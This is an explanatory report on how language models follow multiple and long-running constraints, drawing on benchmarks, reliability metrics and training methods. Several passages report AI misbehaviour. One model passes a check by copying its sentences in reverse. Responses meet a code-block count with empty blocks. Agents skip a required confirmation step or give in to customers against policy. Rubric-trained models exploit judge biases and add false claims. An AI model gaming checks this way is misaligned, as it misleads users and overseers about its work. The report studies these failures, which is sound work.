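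The simplest version of the product rule, which keeps the single-constraint rate fixed at 70.7 per cent, still comes close to the average for all models. It predicts joint success of 6.2 per cent at eight constraints and 1.6 per cent at twelve, compared with the observed 5.7 and 1.4. This is largely luck, because the rule ignores two effects that happen to cancel: each constraint becomes harder to meet as others are added, which lowers joint success, and failures cluster, which raises it. The effects don't cancel for individual models. GPT-5.5 met 98.4 per cent of single constraints, so the rule predicts 89 per cent joint success at seven, but the observed rate was below 50. Claude 4.7 Opus met 78.9 per cent, which predicts 31 per cent at five, but the observed rate was at least 50. A company choosing a model should therefore test it with about as many constraints as its own requests contain.

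### Constraints that get in each other's way

Vasileva's correlation measures whether failures on two constraints coincide when both are present. It can miss cases where the presence of one constraint makes another harder to follow. Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, looked for such interference by comparing how often a model followed both instructions in a pair with the rate expected from its success on each instruction separately. They used 22 instructions of the kind companies put in prompts, such as a word limit, a set number of bullet points or output in JSON (a data format that software can read).

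Of the 231 possible pairs of instructions, 15 were logically impossible, such as at most 50 words together with at least 150. Anand and Chattaraj report that about 12 per cent of the rest failed significantly more often than the instructions' separate rates predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance, never gave exactly five bullet points and a section on assumptions in the same response, perhaps because it listed the assumptions as further bullets. The 12 per cent figure is uncertain because it lies just outside the paper's confidence interval of 4.6 to 11.6 per cent, and they acknowledge that the count depends on the significance rule they chose. But some interference clearly exists, mostly where two instructions affect the same part of the layout. The JSON instruction alone was incompatible with nine others.

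Anand and Chattaraj gave models random sets drawn from 22 instructions. The share of instructions that the models followed fell from about 96 per cent with one instruction to about 83 per cent with five. With twenty, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed 60 per cent, Gemini 2.5 Flash 43 per cent and GPT-5-mini 20 per cent. No model could have scored 100 per cent at twenty, because Anand and Chattaraj deliberately kept sets that were impossible to follow in full. A random set of 20 of the 22 instructions has an 82 per cent chance of asking for both at most 50 words and at least 150. They argue that real prompts aren't screened for contradictions either, which is true, but few people would contradict themselves that often.

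Contradictions get into prompts that several people edit over time, and models then have to break at least one instruction. Vasileva deliberately included some prompts that were impossible to satisfy. When a required word contained a forbidden letter, all 15 models tended to use the word anyway. When a prompt had many constraints that couldn't all be met, models almost always missed exact word or character counts but usually still avoided a forbidden word.

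### Planning, correcting and trying again

Vasileva found that asking three models to plan before they wrote made almost no difference to how well they met the constraints, which suggests that disorganisation isn't why they fail. At eight constraints, her fitted curves put the constraint-level rate at 63.9 per cent with a plan and 64.0 per cent in a control that had the same number of tokens but no request to plan. GPT-5.5 and one other model planned every time, so they didn't ignore the request. Her explanation is that joint success depends on how reliably a model meets each constraint, and a plan doesn't change that. A model that miscounts words, for example, will presumably still miscount them after planning to write exactly 50.

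Trying again helps, but less than it would if the attempts were independent. If a model has a 40 per cent chance of success and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is $1 - 0.6^5$, or 92 per cent. In Vasileva's test, five attempts raised success by at most 22 to 24 percentage points, whereas independent attempts would have raised it by 51 to 54. The five texts were almost always different, but they tended to fail in the same way. Asking a model to check and correct its own response raised success by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not raise it for Claude 4.7 Opus. With either method, a model could handle at most one or two more constraints.

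Five attempts also help only if someone can pick out the good one. A program can check the word limit, but the manager would have to read all five summaries to find the one with the right tone.

### Constraints spread over a conversation

Vasileva's test gives all the constraints in one prompt, while ComplexIF, by Xu and colleagues, spreads them over a conversation. Xu and colleagues took requests from existing tests and had a language model remove the original constraints. Another model then played the user and developed each request over 4 to 10 turns. The verifiable part has 1,245 tasks, each with one to three constraints from IFBench worked into different turns. The model under test writes only the last response, which must meet all of them. The other part has 1,471 tasks with a median of six semantic constraints, such as keeping the tone of a tour guide, and its scores are averages over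 three LLM judges.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 14 models on the verifiable tasks, met every constraint in only 48.4 per cent of them. The mean across models was 25.1 per cent. The average fell from 33.4 per cent with one constraint to 20.5 per cent with two and 12.5 per cent with three, so each extra constraint reduced the remaining successes by nearly 40 per cent. Most models, weak or strong, kept about a third of their single-constraint rate at three constraints, though the two Gemini models kept about half.

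This fall is much smaller than the product rule predicts, since $0.334^2$ is 11.2 per cent and $0.334^3$ is 3.7 per cent. One reason is that, unlike in Vasileva's test, the success rate for individual constraints didn't fall as more were added. It was 33 per cent with one constraint, 40 per cent with two and 38 per cent with three. Failures also clustered. Xu and colleagues found that every model did better than its own prediction under independence, by about 3 points at two constraints and 6 points at three. They attribute this to tasks in which every constraint is hard to meet. In one analysis of 1,168 tasks, 36 per cent were solved by none of the 14 models.

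Xu and colleagues filtered out unsolvable tasks, which may also have made the decline look gentler. A task with three hard constraints is less likely to pass the filter than a task with one, so the three-constraint tasks that remained may have easier constraints on average. If so, a user who adds two constraints to a given request should expect success to fall more steeply than from 33.4 to 12.5 per cent.

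Models didn't lose track of constraints over these conversations. Xu and colleagues found no detectable difference in success between conversations of 4 and 10 turns, and models met constraints from the first message about as often as those from the last few. The manager would probably gain little by repeating the word limit halfway through a conversation this long, though much longer conversations may be different.

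Reasoning before answering raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3 to 37.6 per cent and the smaller Qwen3.5 9B's from 16.0 to 28.0. GPT-OSS 120B scored 12.7 per cent at low reasoning effort and 23.1 at high. These gains may be consistent with Vasileva's finding that planning doesn't help, because a model that reasons at length can also draft a response, count the words and start again, which is closer to her correction and retry tests than to writing a plan. Reasoning also increased the average length of the Qwen models' output from about 700 tokens to between 5,300 and 6,100.

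On the semantic tasks, models met 90.6 per cent of individual constraints, and their task-level rates ranged from 53.0 to 76.5 per cent. The choice of judge changed a model's task-level rate by 7.1 points on average but hardly affected the ranking. The average task-level rate fell from 75.7 per cent with one to three constraints to 28.3 per cent with 15 to 20. The product rule again gives too low a figure, 6 per cent, based on 16.5 constraints per task with about 84 per cent of them met. The gap is wide, though the exact figures are uncertain because there were only 24 of these long tasks.

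### No fixed limit

Vasileva notes that her ceiling of five or six constraints is close to the number of items people can hold in short-term memory, though she doesn't claim that the cause is the same. Tests with other constraints suggest that the similarity is a coincidence. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, a meaningless text and a list of rules for replacing one word with another. The model could apply 37 or 38 rules and still make 95 per cent of the replacements correctly, but only 18 or 19 when every word in the text needed replacing. The number of instructions a model can handle therefore depends heavily on the type of instruction and how much work each one creates.

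In *Control Large Language Models via Divide and Conquer*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked models to write a text containing a set of random words. GPT-3.5 included all of them 98 per cent of the time with three words, but only 13 per cent of the time with fifteen. If it had remained as reliable on each word, it would have included all fifteen about 90 per cent of the time, so nearly all of the fall came from its becoming less reliable on each word as the number of words grew. Li and colleagues could largely reverse the fall by asking for a second text that had to include only the missing words, and then merging the two. In a recipe task with fifteen ingredients, this raised GPT-3.5's success rate from 54 to 100 per cent.

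In IFScale, a test from 2025, 20 models wrote business reports that had to include between 10 and 500 given words. According to Kutomanov, even the best models included only 68 per cent of the words when given 500. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports that the strongest models in that test held steady up to a certain number of instructions and then declined more sharply, so a prompt that works well with 50 rules may not work with 150. Kutomanov also describes a test by Eliav in which five models were given 10 to 160 rules and a program checked whether they followed them. By 80 rules, nearly every response from every model broke at least one. This is unsurprising under the product rule, since a model that follows each of 80 rules 95 per cent of the time follows all of them less than 2 per cent of the time.

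*When Instructions Multiply* (2025) tested up to ten more familiar constraints at once, such as including a title or writing a set number of sentences. Kutomanov reports that the number of instructions alone predicted the task-level success rate with an error of about 10 per cent. The study also shows that a lenient judge can greatly overstate this rate. With ten instructions, it was 65.7 per cent when an LLM judged the responses and 21.3 per cent when programs checked them.

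The number of constraints predicts success less well when the types of constraint also change. *VCIFBench* (2026), which tests instructions about videos, found that the task-level rate fell from 57.1 per cent with two constraints to 7.5 per cent with eight, though only 12 instructions had eight. Gemini 3 Pro, however, did better with five constraints than with four. The four-constraint instructions more often required particular content from the video, while those with five more often required bullet points, plain text or a particular tone, which were easier for this model.

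### Steps, conditions and nesting

All these tests add constraints side by side, but real instructions often have more structure, as when a manager writes, "If sales fell, explain why in the first section; otherwise start with the forecast." ComplexBench, a test from 2024, distinguished four ways of combining constraints. They can apply at the same time, follow one another, depend on a condition, or be nested inside one another. Its final score takes these dependencies into account. The dependencies matter because a model that misjudges whether sales fell will write the wrong first section, even if it writes that section well.

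*CCR-Bench* (Xue, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions of this kind on eight models from 2024 and 2025. One part had 70 tasks, such as booking a flight or handling a customer's request, which required calling tools in the right order. Some procedures branched on a condition, and others contained a second procedure that the model had to start without being told to and then return from. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 70 per cent of the tasks exactly as instructed, and no other model exceeded 53 per cent. Success declined as the chain of tool calls grew longer, and it was lower when one procedure contained another (19 tasks) than when none did (36 tasks). These groups are small, and nested procedures usually have more steps to get wrong, so the results don't isolate the effect of nesting. The results are consistent with the product rule applied to steps. Gemini made 84.4 per cent of the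 required calls and moves correctly but completed only 70 per cent of the tasks, because one wrong step is enough to fail a task.

Xue and colleagues also wrote 64 instructions with two to six constraints in which form and content depend on each other. Gemini 2.5 Pro met 75.8 per cent of the individual constraints but met all of them in only 6.4 per cent of its responses. Even if every instruction had six constraints, the product rule would give 19 per cent. The failures were spread across responses instead of clustered, probably because nearly every instruction contained a very hard constraint. Xue and colleagues chose constraints that models often fail, such as word limits, and models did worst on the constraints on form. If a request has four constraints that a model meets 95 per cent of the time and one that it meets 10 per cent of the time, the model meets 78 per cent of the constraints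 on average but meets all five only 8 per cent of the time. The manager would then gain more by dropping or loosening the one hard constraint than by dropping two easy ones.

### Do artificial constraints overstate everyday failure?

Some tests use constraints that users rarely set, such as avoiding the letter "e". Vasileva adjusted her constraints so that models would meet each one between 20 and 80 per cent of the time on its own, and rejected those that were too easy. Her starting rate of 72 per cent therefore partly reflects how she chose the constraints. ComplexIF includes a request for a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with the letters A to Z in order, and 12 of the 14 models never managed it in 369 attempts.

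Success rates start much higher for more ordinary constraints. In *When Instructions Multiply*, GPT-4o given a single instruction always succeeded at adding a title or avoiding commas, and it avoided forbidden keywords 95 per cent of the time. It met a required number of sentences 73 per cent of the time and a specific number of characters 62 per cent of the time. A natural task can also help. Li and colleagues found that the Llama 2 models succeeded about 30 per cent more often when the five words they had to include were ingredients in a recipe instead of random words.

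Artificial constraints can also make models look better than they are. When Vasileva asked for a certain number of code blocks, 82 per cent of the passing responses contained empty ones. In another task, the word counts of seven sentences had to read the same forwards and backwards. Claude 4.7 Opus drafted, counted and revised its sentences but still missed by one word in two places. Llama 3.1 405B passed by copying its first three sentences in reverse order at the end, though a user would probably prefer Claude's failed attempt.

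Real requests can also be hard. Xue and colleagues built 40 tasks from a medical service's logs, choosing those with many conditions or distracting information. The best model met 81.7 per cent of the individual constraints, and 41.5 per cent of its responses met every constraint in the task. Typical mistakes were adding content that the instructions prohibited and drawing conclusions that went beyond the source.

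The best estimate for a request like the board summary probably comes from the semantic part of ComplexIF. On tasks with four to six constraints, the 14 models met all of them about 72 per cent of the time on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 82 per cent of the time. Opus may have had an advantage, since Xu and colleagues kept only tasks it had already solved once. The figures also depend on LLM judges and don't cover the instruction to save a draft without sending it. Newer models should do better, but they would have to meet each constraint about 98 per cent of the time for the manager to expect nine correct summaries in ten. Artificial tests therefore exaggerate how often models miss a single constraint, but small failure rates add up just as much in ordinary requests.

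## Whether compliance survives rewording, repetition and long conversations

Most of the scores so far come from sending one wording of a request once. But the finance manager needs a board summary every quarter. She will word the request slightly differently each time, and she may ask in the middle of a long conversation. Even if she pastes in the same text, the response will vary. Any of these differences can make a request that worked one quarter fail the next.

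### Rewording

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, built a test of rewording called IFEval++. They had a language model write nine close variants, or "cousin prompts", for each prompt in IFEval. Three cousins reword the prompt, three add a compatible constraint, and three change a detail such as the number of words. For example, one prompt asks for a blog post about sleep of at least 400 words. One of its cousins asks for around 450 words, and another adds a request for plain text with a blank line between paragraphs. The checking program tests whether the response meets every constraint except the added ones.

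Their measure, reliable@k, gives a model credit for a request only if it passes all $k$ versions. If $s_j$ is 1 when the response to version $j$ passes and 0 when it fails, then for each request

$$\text{reliable@}k = \prod_{j=1}^{k} s_j$$

and the model's score is the average over all requests.

GPT-5 passed 95.9 per cent of the original IFEval prompts but passed all ten versions of only 78.4 per cent, which was still the best result among 46 models. It failed at least one of the nine variants for 18.3 per cent of the prompts it had passed in their original form, compared with 54.7 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Gemma 3 27B ranked 17th of the 26 open models on the original prompts but 7th on all ten versions, so the model with the higher IFEval score isn't always the safer choice for someone whose requests vary.

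Requiring GPT-5 to pass all ten versions lowers its score even if every version is equally easy, because it has ten chances to fail. A model that passed each version 97.6 per cent of the time, with independent failures, would also pass all ten 78.4 per cent of the time. These figures therefore don't mean that GPT-5 does much worse on a typical variant than on the original. The manager can expect any one wording of a simple request to work, but one success is weaker evidence than she might think that the next nine will all work.

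Rewording alone reduced compliance the least. GPT-5 passed the original and all three reworded versions of 90.4 per cent of requests, compared with 88.7 per cent for changed details and 86.5 per cent for added constraints. This is probably because a reworded prompt calls for the same response, while the other changes give the model something new to plan. But when Dong and colleagues varied the word limit for Qwen3-8B, even changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" sometimes made many responses fail.

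### Repetition

Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a good response one time and a bad one the next. Dong and colleagues avoided most of this variation by having models always pick the most likely next word. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) set out to measure it in *τ-bench*. Their agents serve customers of an online shop or an airline, with a language model playing the customer. Each agent has a policy document and tools that read and change a database. At the end, a program compares the database with the only outcome that the policy and the customer's wishes allow.

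Researchers who test programming often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. That is reasonable when a program can pick out the attempt that works. A customer gets only one attempt, so Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k ("pass hat k"), the chance that all $k$ attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds at task $i$ with probability $p_i$, and there are $N$ tasks, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-p_i)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i^{\,k}$$

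If an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time on every task, it will succeed in all of eight attempts at a task only 17 per cent of the time ($0.8^8$), although at least one attempt will almost certainly work. But an agent can also average 80 per cent with success rates that differ between tasks.

| How the agent averages 80% | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 17% | almost 100% |
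| 100% on half the tasks, 60% on the other half | 51% | almost 100% |
| 100% on four fifths of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 80% | 80% |

The estimate $0.8^8$ is right only for the first agent. It is too low for the others because they keep succeeding at easy tasks however often they repeat them. The tasks in τ-bench did differ in difficulty. GPT-4o completed about 61 per cent of the shop tasks on a single attempt and about 25 per cent on all eight. If the tasks had been equally difficult, the second figure would have been about 2 per cent ($0.61^8$).

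The average also doesn't show how often an agent succeeds on a particular user's kind of task. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the example of an agent that succeeds 20 per cent of the time on three quarters of its tasks and 80 per cent on the rest. It averages 35 per cent, which is not its success rate on any of the tasks. More attempts at the same tasks would reveal this pattern, but Milletarì and Kundu point out that no number of attempts can show how the agent would do on tasks outside the test.

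Pass^k is easy to misread when it is estimated from few runs. Researchers estimate it from $n$ runs with $c$ successes as $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. *AgentWorld* (2026) applies this to an agent that succeeded in 8 of 10 runs. Only one of the 45 possible groups of eight contains no failure, so the estimate is 2.2 per cent, which *AgentWorld* presents as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate is 80 per cent, however, that chance is 17 per cent. Ten runs are too few to estimate it reliably. The formula is right on average over many such experiments, but a single experiment gives 2 per cent after eight successes, 20 per cent after nine and 100 per cent after ten.

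Newer agents still vary from one attempt to the next. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested agents on analytical work in several stages, with three attempts at each task. In one group of tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash got every decision right in at least one attempt on 54.2 per cent of tasks, but in all three attempts on only 31.2 per cent. In another group it never succeeded, so its results were consistent but useless. GPT-6 Astra was steady on the tasks labelled "stop", where it solved a task in all three attempts if it solved it at all. Claude Sonnet 5 was also steadier on those tasks than on the ones labelled "go", while GLM-5.3-Flash showed the opposite pattern. Because steadiness varies with the agent and the type of task, a company would have to run its own tasks several times to learn how steady an agent is on them.

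### Is reliability improving as fast as accuracy?

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used twelve metrics, grouped under four dimensions of reliability borrowed from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The models worked as agents on τ-bench's airline tasks and on GAIA, a test of general assistance that involves browsing the web and handling files. Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded each task five ways, made tools fail a fifth of the time, and changed details such as data formats. They left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks because others had found errors in them.

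Princeton researchers conclude that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. In their *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on the GAIA benchmark than the models they replaced.

Their overall score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. They leave safety out because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. The next table gives the average published scores for the four least accurate agents and for the four most accurate.

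| | What it measures | Least accurate four | Most accurate four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of tasks completed | 29% | 78% |
| Consistency | Same outcome, actions and cost on each run | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept when tools fail, formats change or the wording changes | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Predictability | How well the agent's stated confidence matches its success | 0.52 | 0.81 |
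| Overall reliability | Average of the three rows above | 0.73 | 0.86 |

Accuracy rises by 49 points and overall reliability by only 13, but part of this contrast comes from how the scores work. Robustness compares each agent with its own normal accuracy, so an agent that seldom succeeds can still score well, and the weakest agents have almost no room to improve. Consistency has a similar problem. The outcome consistency score for each task is $(2\hat{p}-1)^2$, where $\hat{p}$ is the share of the five runs that succeeded, so it is 1 whether all five runs succeed or all five fail. The least accurate agent completed 16.7 per cent of its tasks and scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, mostly because of tasks it failed in all five runs. An agent with 50.3 per cent accuracy scored 0.55.

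It is fairer to compare how much of the shortfall the better agents have removed. They fail 22 per cent of tasks, against 71 per cent for the weaker group, a fall of 69 per cent. The gap between overall reliability and a perfect score of 1 falls by 47 per cent. Reliability still improves more slowly, but the difference is much smaller than when the gains are measured in points (49 against 13).

The way the metrics are combined exaggerates the lag but doesn't create it. The lag also appears in outcome consistency alone, which rises from 0.72 to 0.84, removing 43 per cent of the shortfall from 1. That could still reflect weak agents failing consistently, so it helps to compare each agent's inconsistency with the most that its accuracy would allow. By that measure, inconsistency falls by about a third, from 36 to 24 per cent of the maximum.

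Predictability is the only dimension that improves a lot, but its score may make recent agents look better than they are. The score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). An agent that always claimed to be certain of success would score the same as its accuracy. The three most accurate agents complete 79 to 80 per cent of tasks and score 0.80 or 0.81, so on this measure their confidence was barely more informative than constant certainty.

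A review on PREreview of an earlier version questioned the equal weights and whether correlated metrics count the same quality twice. Rabanser and colleagues accept that other weights may suit other uses, and *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses their measures but reports them separately. That seems wise, because the manager would care a lot about whether the summary is right every time but very little about whether the agent opened the files in the same order.

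The four most accurate agents kept only 84 to 90 per cent of their normal accuracy when someone reworded the task, although they handled failing tools almost perfectly. This loss is an average across reworded tasks, unlike the drop in IFEval++.

### Long conversations

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested how well models follow constraints over conversations of 50 turns (a turn is a user message and its reply). They took constraints from real conversations, such as "All responses must be snarky", and removed those that models tend to meet without being told to or that judges disagree about. A scripted user then asked a series of everyday questions. An LLM judge scored every reply, passing it only if it met all the constraints in force at that point.

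Accuracy fell over the conversation in every version of the test. With one constraint, set in the first turn, it dropped by an average of 26 per cent across 11 models. It dropped by 38 per cent with three constraints set at the start, and by 63 per cent when constraints were added one at a time up to three. Part of the 63 per cent drop reflects the increase from one constraint to three. But after the third constraint was added, models also did worse than when they had received all three at the start, so adding constraints over time seems to make them harder to follow. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12 per cent with one constraint but 40 per cent when constraints accumulated.

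Length alone doesn't explain the decline. In another version, the user replaced the constraint every five or ten turns, and accuracy returned to its first-turn level each time, even at turn 41. Models could evidently follow a new instruction late in a conversation but had more trouble continuing to follow an old one. It might therefore help the manager to restate her word limit after a few dozen turns, though Canaverde and colleagues tested new constraints, not reminders.

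Accuracy may have fallen partly because the researchers cut off the oldest part of any conversation that grew too long for a model, which could have removed the instruction itself. This can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell by 27 per cent on average in a mixed version of the test whose active constraints were never more than 15 turns old. The judge wrongly rejected about 12 per cent of replies that were meant to satisfy a constraint. At that rate, a perfect model would score only about 69 per cent with three constraints, so the changes over time are more informative than the scores themselves.

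In EvolIF, the test from *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a simulated user changes topics, returns to old ones, and adds, alters or drops constraints. The session ends when the model has failed three turns in a row, which represents a user losing patience. GPT-5 lasted 19.3 turns on average and met every constraint in 14.1 of them. Its share of fully successful turns in each session, averaged over sessions, was 66.4 per cent, the highest of ten models. The 2026 version of the paper calls this the "stability score". It can't reach 100 per cent because every session ends with three failures, so a session of 19 turns can score at most 84 per cent.

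GPT-5's failures came in runs. It succeeded in 73 per cent of turns over all sessions. If turns were independent, a model with that success rate would last about 68 turns before failing three times in a row, but GPT-5 lasted 19. After a failed turn, it succeeded in the next one only 29 per cent of the time, and no other model did better. Ending sessions after three straight failures lowers this figure somewhat, since the last two failures always follow another failure. The runs probably also occur because constraints carry over from turn to turn, so a model that can't produce the required share of capital letters in one reply is likely to fail again in the next.

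MultiChallenge (Deshpande, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the model a finished conversation and scores only its reply to the last message. Some tasks test whether the model remembers an instruction from the start, and others whether it keeps track of successive edits or contradicts itself. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed only 41.4 per cent of the tasks. Every model sees the same history, so the comparison between models is fair, but the test can't show when in a conversation a model starts to fail.

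ComplexIF found no difference in compliance between conversations of 4 and 10 turns, while SEQUOR found a decline. The two tests differ in more than conversation length, so these results may not contradict each other.

| Test | Turns | Replies scored | Who wrote the earlier replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexIF | 4 to 10 | The last | Not the model under test |
| MultiChallenge | Up to about 12 | The last | Not the model under test |
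| SEQUOR | 50 | All | The model under test |
| EvolIF | Until three failures in a row | All | The model under test |

The range of turns doesn't seem to fully explain the difference in results. A decline too small to notice over 10 turns could become large over 50, but in the version of SEQUOR with a new constraint every ten turns, accuracy jumped back up at turn 11, so it must already have fallen noticeably by turn 10.

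The conversation history probably matters more. A ComplexIF conversation contains none of the tested model's own mistakes. In SEQUOR, if a model drops the required snarky tone at turn 8, its plain reply is part of the history at turn 9, and it may well continue in that style. Scoring every reply also shows such slips building up within a conversation, whereas scoring only the last reply allows comparisons only between conversations.

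The tasks also differ. In ComplexIF, the user develops a single request, so its constraints stay relevant, while in SEQUOR the user moves on to new questions. SEQUOR also tested mostly smaller open models. Neither test varied these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown. ComplexIF is closer to the situation of a manager who spends ten turns refining one summary, and SEQUOR to that of a manager who asks for a cautious tone in the morning and expects it all day.

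### When instructions conflict

When a user replaces one of her own instructions, the model should follow the later one, and SEQUOR suggests that models do this well. Conflicts are harder to handle when the instructions differ in authority, as when a user asks for something that a company's system prompt forbids. *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 3,538 examples in which instructions of different rank either agreed or conflicted. Every model did much worse when they conflicted, and the best open model resolved only 48 per cent of the conflicts correctly.

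τ-bench contains conflicts of this kind in a more natural form. In one task, a customer asks to change a basic economy flight, which the airline's policy does not allow. The agent has to refuse the change and offer what the policy does permit, which is to cancel the flight and book another.

More recent agents break such rules much less often. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton used an LLM judge to check the full record of each τ-bench conversation for four kinds of violation, including giving in to a customer who tries to get around the policy. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount, which usually results from an arithmetic mistake rather than from giving in to the customer. Across both of their tests, the share of tasks without a violation ranged from 67 per cent for the weakest agent to 99 per cent for the best.

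Reading the whole record matters because the final result can look right even when the agent has broken a rule. τ-bench's policy requires the agent to get the customer's confirmation before it returns an item. An agent that skips this step still passes the program's check because it leaves the database in the correct state.

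## How models are trained to follow constraints, and what helps at the time of use

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with one overall score for each answer. Developers have since added rewards that depend on whether an answer meets each constraint.

### Rewards from a program

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program takes the place of the people or models that would otherwise rate the responses. Pyatkin and colleagues, who built IFBench, trained several small models this way. Each prompt goes through five steps:

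1. The researchers take an ordinary request and attach one or more constraints (up to six in some runs), avoiding combinations that contradict each other.
2. The model writes 16 responses.
3. A short program for each constraint checks every response.
4. Each response earns a reward for every constraint it meets.
5. An algorithm called GRPO adjusts the model so that responses with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

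GRPO gives response $i$ the score

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar{r}$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Suppose the only constraint is a 300-word limit and four of the 16 summaries meet it. Those four score +1.7 and the other twelve score −0.6. If all 16 are too long, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from them, so the method needs constraints that the model already meets some of the time.

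This training raised an eight-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 from 81.1 to 92.2 per cent on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 per cent on IFBench. The training included IFEval's constraint types, so the gain there largely reflects practice on those types. The gain on IFBench shows that the improvement carried over to types the model had not practised, though it still failed more than half the time. The improvement was uneven, with success on IFBench's constraints on words rising from 7.0 to 48.1 per cent, but on counting only from 45.3 to 53.1.

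Models followed constraints better when their training was more varied. Training with up to five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with up to three, even though IFBench prompts have at most two. Models did worse when the test used a different range of numbers from their training, such as limits of 1 to 20 sentences after practice only with limits of 20 to 40, so they evidently hadn't learned to obey limits in general.

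Ordinary answers got worse. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers to everyday requests with a reference model's, Tülu's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3, though its scores in mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed. Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate responses to the constrained prompts without showing it the constraints, and it rated the untrained model's higher. Unlike the AlpacaEval comparison, this one is a little unfair, since a recipe that never repeats a word looks bad to a judge who doesn't know the prompt asked for that.

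To address this, the researchers added a second reward from a model trained on human preferences. A response that met its constraints gained a point if this model also rated it highly, and lost half a point if not. The AlpacaEval score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell to 30, leaving only about a quarter of the earlier gain on that benchmark. The runs also differed in other settings, so a better compromise may exist.

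GRPO also doesn't identify where a response went wrong, because it rewards or penalises the whole text. In *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead corrected the first violation, usually by replacing one or two tokens, and trained the model only on the correction. They tested constraints on the model's reasoning, such as an instruction to reason in Chinese. Qwen3-32B complied 13 per cent of the time before training, 64 per cent after GRPO and 97 per cent after training on corrections. However, the corrected model complied with new kinds of instruction only 34 per cent of the time. Another version, trained on a fixed set of corrections, complied less often with the familiar kinds (87 per cent) but more often with the new ones (68 per cent).

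### Rewards from a rubric

No program can check for a cautious tone, so developers also train models with an LLM judge and a rubric. He et al. did this with Llama 4 Maverick. They trained one copy of the model on thousands of rubrics written by experts, to turn requests into lists of criteria. They trained another copy to judge responses, which raised its agreement with experts from an F1 of 0.515 to 0.728. Reinforcement learning with these two copies raised the model's score on *AdvancedIF* from 51.4 to 58.1 per cent.

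Their reward was 1 if a response met every criterion and 0 otherwise, which matches the task-level pass rate. When they instead rewarded the share of criteria met, the average score was only 53.6 per cent. This partial credit worked better than the all-or-nothing reward on long conversations (64.4 against 56.4 per cent), but it left the model worse than before training on single requests with many constraints.

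*VerIF* uses programs to check hard constraints and a judge to check soft ones. A model trained with both scored 84.5 per cent on IFEval, while one trained without the judge scored 74.7 per cent. The gap is surprising because programs can check everything in IFEval.

The weak point of rubric training is that a model can get a high score from the judge without doing what the user asked. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the judge's score as the sum of true quality, the judge's biases (such as scoring long answers higher) and random error. Training raises this sum, possibly by exploiting the biases.

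Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They trained a small model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. At regular intervals, three stronger models rechecked the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. When GPT-4o-mini judged medical answers, all three rejected 39 per cent of these verdicts early in training and 65 per cent by the end. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. In about a third of the wrong verdicts, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them, which is a good reason to write one criterion per constraint.

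A more accurate judge did not solve the problem, because the rubrics were incomplete. The three strong models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they graded with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent when they compared the two without it. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and the trained model wrote longer answers with more false claims. Rubrics for requests like the board summary would probably contain more bans and limits, so the effect may be smaller for them.

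*Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves a random part of each rubric out of the reward at every training step, which makes judges harder to exploit. The method worked best when it left out 30 to 50 per cent of the rubric, but it can't add criteria that the rubric never included.

### Does reasoning before answering help?

In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that asking models to reason step by step usually made them less compliant. On IFEval, 13 of 14 models did worse, and Llama 3 8B met 59.0 per cent of constraints instead of 75.2. Reasoning helped models follow formats and include rare keywords. But they sometimes neglected simple limits while planning the content, or added text meant to be helpful, such as an explanation after a required closing phrase. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did almost as well with its built-in reasoning on (90.2 per cent) as with it off (90.6 per cent).

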